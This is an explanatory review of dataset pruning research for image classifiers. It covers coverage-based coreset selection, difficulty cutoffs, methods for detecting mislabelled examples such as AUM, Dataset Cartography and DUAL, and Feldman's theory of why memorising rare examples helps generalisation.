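Paul and colleagues suggested that a subset of only the hardest examples leaves out whole groups of pictures that appear in the test set. Zheng and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement:

coverage distance = average, over test pictures, of the distance to the nearest kept picture

The distance is measured between the two pictures' features in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on all the data. A low value means good coverage. Zheng and colleagues ignored test pictures that this network got wrong, because some of them lay very far from everything else.

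They also proved a bound that explains why the distance should matter. Suppose the network has zero loss on every kept example, and take another picture within distance r of a kept one. If the loss changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it can have grown by at most λr. The right label may also differ between the two pictures. If the probability of each class changes by at most μ per unit of distance, there are C classes, and the loss is never above L, this adds at most μrLC. The average loss on the whole training set is then at most

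r × (λ + μLC) + a small term for chance

The bound holds with a probability that depends on the share of all pictures lying within r of a kept one. Its chance term shrinks as the dataset grows. With 50,000 pictures, 95% of them covered and a 90% chance of the bound holding, the chance term is about 0.005 × L.

For CIFAR-10, the coverage distances and accuracies were:

| Share kept | Random: distance | Random: accuracy | Most forgotten: distance | Most forgotten: accuracy |
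|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.496 | 94.33% | 0.492 | 95.36% |
| 50% | 0.509 | 93.40% | 0.511 | 95.29% |
| 30% | 0.532 | 90.94% | 0.551 | 90.56% |
| 20% | 0.552 | 87.98% | 0.580 | 62.74% |
| 10% | 0.589 | 79.04% | 0.631 | 34.03% |

When half or more of the pictures are kept, the most-forgotten ones cover the test set about as well as a random subset does, and they train a better network. When fewer are kept, their coverage worsens faster than a random subset's, and the accuracy of the network trained on them collapses. Zheng and colleagues explain that easy pictures tend to lie in dense regions, where one kept picture is close to many test pictures. Mild pruning leaves plenty of pictures in those regions, but severe pruning can empty them.

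The average distance can't be the whole explanation, though. The most-forgotten 20% has a lower coverage distance than a random 10% (0.580 against 0.589) and twice as many pictures, yet a network trained on it is 16 points less accurate. This is probably because the distances use features from a network trained on all the data, while a network trained on the subset has to learn its own. The measure also ignores labels, so a mislabelled picture in the subset counts as good coverage for everything near it.

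### Spreading the subset over the difficulty range

Zheng and colleagues' method, Coverage-centric Coreset Selection or CCS, works with any difficulty score. (A coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the whole dataset.) The procedure is:

1. Delete a chosen fraction of the hardest examples, called the hard cutoff.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width. The bands cover equal ranges of scores, so they can hold very different numbers of examples.
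3. Start with the band that has the fewest examples. Divide the number of places in the subset by the number of bands left, and draw that many examples from the band at random, or take them all if it has too few.
4. Subtract the places used and repeat with the next-smallest band until none are left.

In a hypothetical case, 900 examples remain after the cutoff, in bands of 20, 180 and 700, and CCS must select 100. An equal split would take about 33 from each band, but the smallest has only 20, so CCS takes all of those and 40 from each of the other two. Random selection would take about 2, 20 and 78. CCS therefore selects far more from the sparse bands, which usually hold harder examples, but still keeps a good number from the crowded one. With a single band and no cutoff, CCS is the same as random selection.

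Zheng and colleagues also tried the two parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10, using the forgetting score:

| Share kept | Random subset | Most forgotten | Bands only | Cutting the hardest only | Both (CCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.33 | 95.36 | 95.23 | 91.50 | 95.40 |
| 50% | 93.40 | 95.29 | 95.13 | 88.46 | 95.04 |
| 30% | 90.94 | 90.56 | 90.78 | 85.62 | 92.97 |
| 20% | 87.98 | 62.74 | 81.82 | 80.98 | 90.93 |
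| 10% | 79.04 | 34.03 | 59.35 | 80.62 | 85.70 |

When only 10% of the pictures are kept, sampling evenly across difficulty bands does much better than keeping the most-forgotten pictures, but it is still 20 points below random selection. Dropping the hardest pictures without using bands does about as well as random selection, and combining the two methods beats random selection by nearly 7 points. Even sampling needs the cutoff because it takes as many pictures from the sparse, hardest bands as from the crowded ones, if the sparse bands have enough.

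"Cutting the hardest only" seems to mean keeping just the easiest pictures, which is stricter than the cutoff in CCS. When 70% of the data is kept, the best CCS cutoff is zero, so random selection after that cutoff would have given the random baseline's 94.33%, not 91.50%. The ablation doesn't show how well a moderate cutoff followed by random selection would do.

Favouring hard images a little doesn't work either. Zheng and colleagues sampled images with probabilities that rose smoothly with difficulty. When they kept 10% of CIFAR-10, this gave 77.66% accuracy, slightly worse than uniform random selection.

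When 10% of the examples are kept, CCS covers the test set about as well as random selection, with a coverage distance of 0.592 against 0.589. Keeping the most-forgotten pictures gives poorer coverage (0.631), and CCS doesn't collapse because it avoids this. Its lead over random selection must come from something other than coverage, probably its larger share of moderately hard pictures, from which the network learns more per example.

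Other experiments, by Maharana and colleagues, support this. Instead of drawing pictures at random within each band, they chose them to be as widely spread as possible, and accuracy hardly changed. When they kept 10% of the pictures, it fell from 86.9% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.3% to 57.1% on CIFAR-100. They also found that choosing pictures only for their spread selects too many easy ones.

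In *SubZeroCore*, Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) compared methods that select ImageNet training pictures using only the distances between them. With 10% of the pictures kept, repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen gave 48.11% accuracy. Choosing a subset so that every picture in the full set has a similar one in it gave 52.49%. Their own method, which adds a preference for regions of average density, gave 54.01%, but with 40% kept it beat the second method by only 0.08 points.

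The density preference uses r, the distance from a picture to its Kth nearest neighbour, and weights the picture by

exp(−(r − mean r)² / (2 × variance of r))

The weight is highest for pictures with an average r and falls off on both sides. This makes both outliers and pictures in the most crowded regions less likely to be chosen, much like dropping both ends of a difficulty ranking. It also reduces coverage in the smallest subsets. With 1% of CIFAR-10 kept, 47% of the training pictures had a chosen picture among their K nearest neighbours, with K set so that a random subset would reach about 60%. The method still beat the others that Moser, Nauen and colleagues tested at that size. In such a small subset, it seems better to represent typical pictures well than to have a chosen picture near every training picture.

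### The best cutoff grows as the subset shrinks

Zheng and colleagues searched for the best hard cutoff in steps of 10 percentage points. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but is larger.

| Share kept | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | – | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
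| 10% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The best cutoff never falls as the subset shrinks. It grows from 0 to 30% on CIFAR-10 and from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues' best windows also moved towards easier pictures, so the trend doesn't depend on the bands. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) found the same trend in even smaller subsets of ImageNet and two smaller sets drawn from it. With 50 pictures per class, moderate cutoffs such as 50% or 70% worked best. With only 10, higher ones such as 90% tended to work best.

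Two estimates of how many labels are wrong suggest that most of the examples these cutoffs remove are correctly labelled. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in test sets and had five people judge each one. They confirmed 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, or 0.54%. The rate was 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and 5.83% in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, gave some training pictures a deliberately false label and flagged every other picture whose average margin during training was as low as theirs. This flagged 3% of CIFAR-10 and 13% of CIFAR-100, including some pictures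 that are ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

A 30% cutoff on CIFAR-10 removes 15,000 pictures. Even if the higher estimate is right and the cutoff catches every error, only 1,500 of them, a tenth, have a wrong or ambiguous label. On CIFAR-100, the 50% cutoff removes 25,000 pictures, of which at most about 6,500 would be errors. Most of the removed pictures are therefore correctly labelled, and removing them helps because it makes room for more typical ones. Coverage must explain part of the benefit of dropping hard examples.

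Wrong labels could still explain some of it. Mislabelled examples don't all have the highest difficulty scores, so a cutoff has to be larger than the error rate to remove most of them. They also make up a larger share of a small subset chosen for difficulty. If all 1,500 suspect CIFAR-10 pictures were among the hardest 5,000, they would be 30% of that subset, compared with 3% of the full set. But the same pictures are in the dataset when half of it is kept, and the best cutoff is then zero.

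### When the cutoff removes a rare class

Cutting hard examples can also reduce coverage of classes that have few examples. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, used a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. When they deleted the 20% of pictures with the highest EL2N, the largest class kept 91% of its pictures and the smallest kept 58%. The network had trained on few examples of the smallest class, so those examples tended to have high EL2N, and the cutoff made the class an even smaller share of the data.

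Their solution is to keep a share of each class proportional to its average EL2N. Suppose two equally large classes have averages of 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall share to keep is 30%. The method keeps 20% of the easier class and 40% of the harder one, then looks for the best difficulty window within each. Unequal shares also helped on ordinary CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. When Zhang and colleagues forced EL2N selection and CCS to keep the same share of every class, both did worse.

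## When are the hardest examples mistakes that cause overfitting?

A photograph of a bird labelled "dog" gets a high difficulty score because the network learns from other birds to predict "bird". A large network can still fit the wrong label. Pleiss and colleagues describe a conflict in which weight updates from the mislabelled picture push the network towards "dog", while updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The network can fit both only by learning very specific features of that one image. When a new bird shares those features, the network classifies it as a dog too.

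### How a wrong label spreads

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple example of overfitting to wrong labels. It stores the training set and gives each new picture the label of the most similar stored one, so it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Suppose it stores 1,000 examples from two well-separated classes, and 100 of them have flipped labels. If each stored example is the nearest neighbour of about the same number of test points, about 10% of test points have a mislabelled nearest neighbour and are misclassified. If we delete the 100 hardest examples and 90 of them have flipped labels, 10 wrong labels remain among 900 examples, so the error falls to 10/900, or about 1.1%. The same cut wouldn't help on clean data, because the error would already be zero.

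More generally, let q be the share of labels that are wrong and c the share of examples deleted. Let a be the share of the original set that is both wrong and deleted. Then

error after the cut = (q − a) / (1 − c)

A random cut removes wrong labels in proportion to its size, so a = q × c and the error stays at q. Deleting the easiest half removes no wrong labels, so the error doubles from 10% to 20%. Keeping only the 100 hardest examples leaves 90 wrong labels and gives 90% error, which is worse than guessing. If 20% of all labels are wrong, and 90% of the hardest fifth are again mislabelled, deleting that fifth cuts the error from 20% to 2.5%. If label errors explain the benefit, dropping the hardest examples should therefore beat training on the full dataset, by a margin that grows with the share of wrong labels and disappears when there are none.

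The example leaves out the harm from losing coverage, and it assumes that every wrong label does its full damage. If 10% of labels were flipped, a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest neighbours would misclassify only about 0.9% of test points, because at least three of the five labels would have to be wrong. A network might average out wrong labels in the same way, or fit them so narrowly that they affect few test pictures.

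Pleiss and colleagues measured the damage from wrong labels by randomly mislabelling part of CIFAR-10 and training a ResNet-32, a small image network, on the result. They compared it with a network trained on only the correctly labelled pictures. The last column below shows the error to expect if the network behaved like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is the share of wrong labels plus the ordinary error rate on the rest.

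| Wrong labels | Error, all data | Error, correct labels only | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | 9.0% | 27.2% |
| 40% | 43.3% | 9.7% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 63.3% | 10.8% | 64.3% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 82.5% |

The nearest-neighbour estimate is within three points of this network's error in every case, so nearly all of the wrong labels carried over to its predictions on new pictures. Training on only the correctly labelled fifth of the data gave 12.6% error, against 83.4% for the whole set. But the damage depends on the network and the training recipe. Choi and colleagues' ResNet18 had 17.3% error with 20% wrong labels and 27.3% with 40%, well below what the nearest-neighbour estimate would give.

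### Experiments with wrong labels added

Paul and colleagues shuffled the labels among a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. With ten classes, about a tenth of those pictures would get their own label back by chance, so roughly 9% of the training set ended up mislabelled. They then repeated their sliding-window test, keeping 40% of the data. The best window moved towards the easier pictures and left out more of the hardest ones than the 500 or so it had left out with the original labels.

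Pictures with shuffled labels tended to have higher EL2N scores than the others, and higher scores than they had before the shuffle. Paul and colleagues also tracked how quickly the network's internal comparison of pictures changed from one epoch to the next, in groups of 100 pictures with similar scores. Harder groups generally changed faster. When some labels were shuffled, however, the rate dropped sharply for the very hardest pictures, perhaps because the network was making little progress on them.

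Choi and colleagues went further, with 20% and 40% random wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They ranked the pictures by EL2N, computed on the noisy data, and trained a ResNet18 on several subsets containing 40% of them:

| Training set | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 82.66% | 72.71% |
| Best window | 91.48% | 88.97% |
| Window chosen without the test set | 89.79% | 88.97% |
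| *Moderate Coreset* | 91.35% | 83.42% |
| Random subset | 81.99% | 67.68% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 38.91% | 8.63% |

With 20% wrong labels, training on the best window beat training on the full set by 8.8 points, and with 40% wrong labels it won by 16.3 points. With the original labels, the best window of the same size did 1.8 points worse than the full set. With 40% wrong labels, even a window of 5,000 pictures gave higher accuracy (80.58%) than all 50,000.

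To choose the window without the test set, Choi and colleagues made one change to the ridge-regression method. The usual check against all the training labels would reward agreement with the wrong ones, so they used only the easier half of the data, where wrong labels are rare.

Training on only the hardest 40% of examples gave 8.63% accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This corresponds to the nearest-neighbour case of keeping only the hardest 100 examples. Nearly all the labels in such a subset are wrong, so a network trained on it learns not to predict the correct class.

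*Moderate Coreset*, which keeps images at a middling distance from the centre of their class, did worse than random selection on the original labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, it did almost as well as the best window. A mislabelled image usually lies far from the centre of its labelled class, so the method leaves it out. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy fell from 88.63% when the method kept 30% of the data to 83.42% when it kept 40%. The larger band probably extends into the mislabelled group, which may explain the drop.

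In work first published in 2025, Freese and Theunissen measured accuracy as they pruned training sets down to almost no data. They replaced 30% of the training labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic set of 10,000 points from ten overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions, then deleted examples in order of forgetting score or EL2N. Accuracy collapsed on all three datasets when they deleted the easiest examples first, which is the usual order, but initially improved when they deleted the hardest first.

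Freese and Theunissen compared both orders with an "oracle" that uses the list of wrong labels to delete all the mislabelled examples first, in random order, and then deletes correct examples at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, deleting the hardest first by EL2N performed about as well as the oracle. EL2N had therefore ranked most of the examples with replaced labels among the hardest, and plots of the rankings confirm this. Examples with unchanged labels mostly kept their order relative to one another. Examples that had been hardest before the change tended to look easier with a replaced label, perhaps because a random label sometimes suits an ambiguous picture better than its original one.

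Freese and Theunissen also reversed the rankings on the noiseless data. With moderate cuts, this had little effect and did not bring the improvement seen with noisy labels. There may still have been a loss of a few points, as when Zheng and colleagues kept the easiest 70% of CIFAR-10. With extreme cuts, random selection beat both the original and reversed rankings, which suggested to Freese and Theunissen that a tiny subset needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

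They warn that artificial noise may make pruning look better than it would be on real data, which contain a wider range of problems. They also used heavy noise. A cut at the hard end removes mostly mistakes when 30% of labels are wrong, but mostly correct examples when 1% are, and the score then has to distinguish the mistakes from the hard but correct examples.

### Telling mistakes from useful difficulty

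Several methods try to tell mislabelled examples from hard but correctly labelled ones by following each example through training instead of scoring it once. A network can usually learn to classify a difficult picture of a dog from other dog pictures, though it takes longer. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", the other pictures push the network away from that label, so it doesn't predict "dog" for most of training.

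Pleiss and colleagues average an example's margin over the training epochs so far and call the result the area under the margin, or AUM.

For a hard but correct dog, the "dog" logit ends up above the others, and the AUM is usually small but positive. For the mislabelled bird, the "bird" logit stays on top for most of training, so the AUM is strongly negative. Averaging over epochs matters because the margin in a single epoch is noisy. In one plot in the AUM paper, the margins of a correct and a mislabelled picture cross several times during training, but their running averages separate after a few epochs.

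Zero would be a poor cutoff. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures also have a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead find the cutoff with pictures that they know to be mislabelled:

1. Invent an extra class and move a random sample of training pictures into it. With ten real classes, the sample is one eleventh of the data. Every label in it is certain to be wrong.
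2. Train the network until the first planned reduction in step size, which is about halfway through a normal run and before the network has memorised most wrong labels. Record the AUM of every picture.
3. Set the cutoff at the value that 99% of the sample falls below.
4. Flag every other picture whose AUM is at or below the cutoff.
5. Repeat with a different sample, so that the pictures used as the sample in the first round are checked too.

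The two half-length runs together take about as much computation as training once. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, deleting the flagged pictures cut the test error from 25.0% to 9.8%, close to the 9.0% from training on only the correct labels. With 40% wrong labels, it cut the error from 43.3% to 12.5%. With 80% wrong labels, the error was still 45.6%, compared with 12.6% from training on only the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, deleting the flagged pictures gave a slightly lower error (34.5%) than deleting exactly the ones the experimenters had mislabelled (35.5%). Pleiss and colleagues suspect that the method also found wrong or ambiguous labels in the original dataset.

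AUM is a single number, so it still places difficult and mislabelled examples on one scale. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used two numbers to draw a map of a dataset. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the labelled answer across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Using a language model called RoBERTa-large, they mapped four text datasets and found three regions:

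- **Easy-to-learn** examples have high confidence and low variability, and make up most of the data.
- **Ambiguous** examples have high variability, because the model keeps changing its mind.
- **Hard-to-learn** examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model almost never accepts the label.

The hard-to-learn region often contains labelling errors. One example comes from WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank and two possible answers. The sentence says that Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because one of them managed their fortune poorly, and the blank is that person's name. The dataset gives the answer as Joel, but it should be Jason.

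Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained the model on a third of WinoGrande, selected from different parts of the map. They tested it on WinoGrande's validation set and on WSC, a similar test that other researchers had created.

| Training set | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most confident third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
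| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Ambiguous examples did best. They came within a point of the full set on WinoGrande's own questions and beat it by 1.6 points on the independent test. The hard-to-learn third did nearly as well, so most of it cannot have been mistakes. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels rigorously, and its hard-to-learn region is much thinner than that of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Low confidence is therefore a reason to suspect an example's label, but how often such examples are mislabelled depends on the dataset. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on less than about a quarter of the data, all of it highly ambiguous, training failed altogether. In a 17% subset, replacing a few ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this.

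Dyn-Unc, the score that He and colleagues used to drop the easiest and hardest ImageNet examples, averages this variability over many short windows of training. After deleting 25% of ImageNet, Dyn-Unc gave 79.54% accuracy, compared with 75.05% for a single standard deviation over the first few epochs. The hard pictures that Dyn-Unc deleted were often probable mistakes, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle" because of a small buckle in view. The hard pictures it kept were unusual but recognisable, such as one labelled "black swan" that also contained white swans.

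A network that trains for long enough starts to fit wrong labels too. Its probability for such a label then rises from near zero, so the example may look uncertain and escape deletion. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, therefore measure variability early. At that stage, though, the most variable examples tend to be fairly easy ones that the network is just learning. To favour harder ones, their DUAL score multiplies variability by difficulty within each window of ten epochs:

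DUAL = average over windows of (1 − mean probability of the label) × (standard deviation of that probability)

The table works this out for four invented pictures. In each case, the probability of the label alternates between two values over one window.

| Picture | Probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation | DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Moderately hard | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.211 | 0.063 |
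| Harder | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Mislabelled | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The two middle pictures get the same score from variability alone, but DUAL scores the harder one higher. Like Dyn-Unc, DUAL gives low scores to both the typical picture and the mislabelled one.

Cho and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels randomly made wrong, which gave 10,000 mislabelled pictures. When they kept half of the data, only 116 mislabelled pictures remained, compared with about 5,000 in a random half. When they deleted just 10% of the data, nearly all of the deleted pictures were mislabelled. The scores used for pruning came from a single run of 50 epochs, while Dyn-Unc needed 200.

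### Does the gain grow with the noise?

Cho and colleagues repeated the test with 30% and 40% wrong labels, so we can check the prediction directly. For each noise rate, the table gives the best accuracy from any DUAL subset they tried, without the extra step of adding easier pictures to small subsets. The top row uses the original labels, for which the largest subset they tested kept 70% of the data. The last column gives the accuracy from training on a random subset of the same size with the original labels.

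| Wrong labels added | All the data | Best DUAL subset | Share kept | Gain over all the data | Random subset, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.91% | 77.43% | 70% | −1.5 | 75.15% |
| 20% | 65.28% | 75.40% | 70% | +10.1 | 75.15% |
| 30% | 58.25% | 72.65% | 70% | +14.4 | 75.15% |
| 40% | 52.74% | 69.87% | 50% | +17.1 | 71.68% |

As predicted, the gain over the full set grows with the noise and disappears without it. The pruned noisy sets did about as well as random subsets of the same size with the original labels, or slightly worse. So most of the gain seems to come from removing the mistakes, and little from choosing informative pictures. Dyn-Unc reached similar peaks (74.12%, 71.91% and 69.76% for the three noise rates), but DUAL did better when less of the data was deleted. With 20% wrong labels and 80% of the data kept, DUAL gave 74.79% and Dyn-Unc 71.56%.

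The effect is much smaller with the mistakes that datasets contain naturally. Pleiss and colleagues ran their AUM filter on datasets without adding any noise. These included WebVision50 and the Clothing sets, which contain pictures from web searches, labelled automatically from the search terms.

| Dataset | Share flagged and deleted | Error, all data | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
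| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| Clothing1M | 10.7% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The filter helped most on the web datasets and barely helped on the two with the fewest flagged pictures, again as predicted. On CIFAR-100, deleting more or fewer pictures than the filter flagged gave a higher error, and deleting pictures at random always made the results worse. But the gains are far below the 15 points from the same filter on CIFAR-10 with 20% artificial noise. On Tiny ImageNet, deleting a fifth of the data gained only 0.7 points, so the filter probably discarded many correct but difficult pictures along with the mistakes.

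Errors in the test labels could hide a gain, because a network that avoids a common labelling mistake is marked wrong if the test set contains the same mistake. He and colleagues checked for this using ImageNet-ReaL, a version of the ImageNet test with reassessed labels. Networks scored 84.88% when trained without a quarter of the training set and 84.93% when trained on all of it, so the corrected labels revealed no gain. When they first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million pictures, accuracy on the same test was 87.31% with the pruned set and 87.24% with the full set, a difference too small to show a gain.

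Natural mistakes are also harder to detect because people confuse similar things, so the same wrong label recurs on similar pictures. Pleiss and colleagues imitated this by moving pictures from each class only into the next class on the list, so that, for example, every mislabelled bird became a dog. With 20% of CIFAR-10 mislabelled this way, their filter cut the error from 23.7% to 10.3%. With 40% mislabelled, the error fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%, although training on the correct labels alone gave 10.8%. When 40% of birds are labelled "dog", each mislabelled bird resembles many other pictures with the same wrong label. The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than pictures in the invented class, so the filter leaves most of them in the training set.

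## When are the hardest examples worth keeping?

Cutting the hardest examples removes rare valid ones, such as the hairless cat, along with the mistakes. Real datasets contain many such rare kinds. If together they make up a large part of the data, the hardest examples are valuable, because each may be the network's only training example of a kind that will appear again. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds a theory on this idea.

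### Why memorising a single example can pay

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Each subtype has a frequency α, the chance that a new example belongs to it, and all its members share one label. The mixture is long-tailed if its rare subtypes together make up a large share of the data. A standard case is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

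Suppose a model can't work out a subtype's label from other subtypes, so it needs at least one example. If the training set of n examples contains exactly one, the model can fit it only by memorising its label. The chance of there being exactly one is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), and knowing the label improves accuracy by at most α. With n = 50,000:

| Subtype's frequency | Chance of exactly one training example | Matching cases per 50,000 new ones |
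|---|---|---|
| 10/n | 0.05% | 10 |
| 1/n | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01/n | 1% | 0.01 |

A model almost never depends on a single example to learn a common subtype. An extremely rare subtype may have only one training example, but memorising it barely improves accuracy because the subtype hardly ever recurs. Memorising an example is useful when its subtype has a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With n = 50,000, each such example helps with only about one new case in 50,000, but 5,000 of them would cover a tenth of all new cases.

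The learner can't tell from one example how rare its subtype is. Suppose a problem has two classes, and half the data comes from 500 subtypes that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, while the rest comes from 500,000 subtypes that each have a frequency of one in a million. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the more frequent subtypes and about 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. Memorising all 684 of these examples does no harm, because their labels are correct, and it gives the right answer for the 184 more frequent subtypes, which make up 18% of new cases. Guessing on those cases instead would lose about 9 points of accuracy.

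Feldman's main theorem covers any mixture of frequencies. For examples that are the only one of their subtype, it gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of these examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. τ is the expected frequency of a subtype, given that it appeared exactly once. In the example above it is about 0.27/n. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples, it is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, a model that fits none of them has an error about 7 points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15%. If no subtypes have frequencies near 1/n, the cost of not memorising is negligible.

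The theorem assumes that a label learnt from one example carries over to the rest of its subtype. Feldman shows that if it carries over only partly, the benefit of memorising the example shrinks in proportion. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. The benefit could also be larger than the theorem implies, because memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports.

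### What happens when the memorised examples go

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real pictures. They used the memorisation score and a matching score for the effect of training example i on test example j:

influence = P(correct on j, after training with i) − P(correct on j, after training without i)

Networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-100, and 2,000 more trained on subsets of ImageNet, gave estimates of both scores for every image at once.

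About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while deleting the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The most memorised pictures were also more useful than random ones on CIFAR-100. These groups contain both label errors and rare valid pictures, so the benefit of the valid pictures must have outweighed the harm from the errors. The result doesn't rule out a gain from deleting far fewer pictures, such as the hardest 1% that Paul and colleagues excluded in their best window.

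Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of pictures from the same class in which training on one memorised picture raised the chance of classifying one test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The theory predicts few such pairs in MNIST, because digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, and they found only 35. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs, covering 2.9% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test pictures, of which 774 depended on a single training picture.

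Deleting the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered average accuracy over 100 runs from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures in those pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Networks trained on a random 70% of CIFAR-100 reached 72.3%, so deleting about a thousand chosen pictures lowered accuracy roughly two-thirds as much as deleting 15,000 random ones.

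This is strong evidence that such pictures exist, but it overstates their everyday value. Feldman and Zhang chose them by their effect on the test set, which nobody could do when pruning in practice. When a training picture's influence on a test picture was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, an accident of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

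A simpler removal study, *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (Kishida and Nakayama, 2019), supports the same conclusion. Kishida and Nakayama scored images by their loss early in training, averaged over ten networks, then randomly deleted part of the training set, making either hard or easy images more likely to be removed. On CIFAR-10, deleting mainly hard images consistently lowered accuracy more than deleting mainly easy images or deleting purely at random. Deleting easy images did little harm at first, but accuracy fell sharply once too many were gone.

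Their explanation matches the coverage account, in which a network needs some ordinary examples because most test pictures are ordinary. The best method in their study deleted the easiest examples, a tenth of the data at a time, and rescored the rest after each cut so that the last few of many similar pictures could start to count as hard. With 30% of ImageNet deleted, it beat random deletion by about 1.1 points.

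"Memorised" can mean something different in work on language models. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) measured how well a model had already learned each code example before fine-tuning, so its "most memorised" examples were familiar rather than hard. The best share to delete ranged from 10% to 30%, depending on the model and the measure of success.

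### A rule for keeping or dropping a group

Take a group of similar hard examples. Let f be the share of test cases that resemble them, and p the chance that their labels are right. Let a be the accuracy that the model would reach on those test cases without the group. If the model trains on the group and gives similar test cases the same label, it is right with probability p, so

change in accuracy from keeping the group = f × (p − a)

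The group is worth keeping if p is greater than a. This is a simplified version of Feldman's result for data with label noise, where the cost of not fitting a one-off example is τ times the gap between the chance that its label is right and the chance that the best alternative is. If the label carries over to only some of the similar test cases, the change is smaller but has the same sign. Three invented cases show how the rule works:

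| Group | f | p | a | Effect of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary birds labelled "dog" | 1% | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.9 points |
| Hairless cats labelled "cat" | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.30 | +0.065 points |
| Dog photographs in a set of digits | 0% | any | any | 0 |

The rare cats are worth keeping, although the benefit is too small to show up in most experiments. The mislabelled birds should be removed, because the network can learn the right answer from other birds. Outliers that never occur at test time don't affect accuracy under the rule, so the only reason to delete them is to save compute. They can be hard to identify, though, because a lone outlier can look just like a lone rare cat.

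Doubtful labels can still be worth keeping. A label with a 60% chance of being right helps if the model would otherwise get 20% of such cases right, but does harm if it would get 90% right. Several doubtful labels can also be better than one, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. This doesn't work if the mistakes come from one annotator who consistently confused two species.

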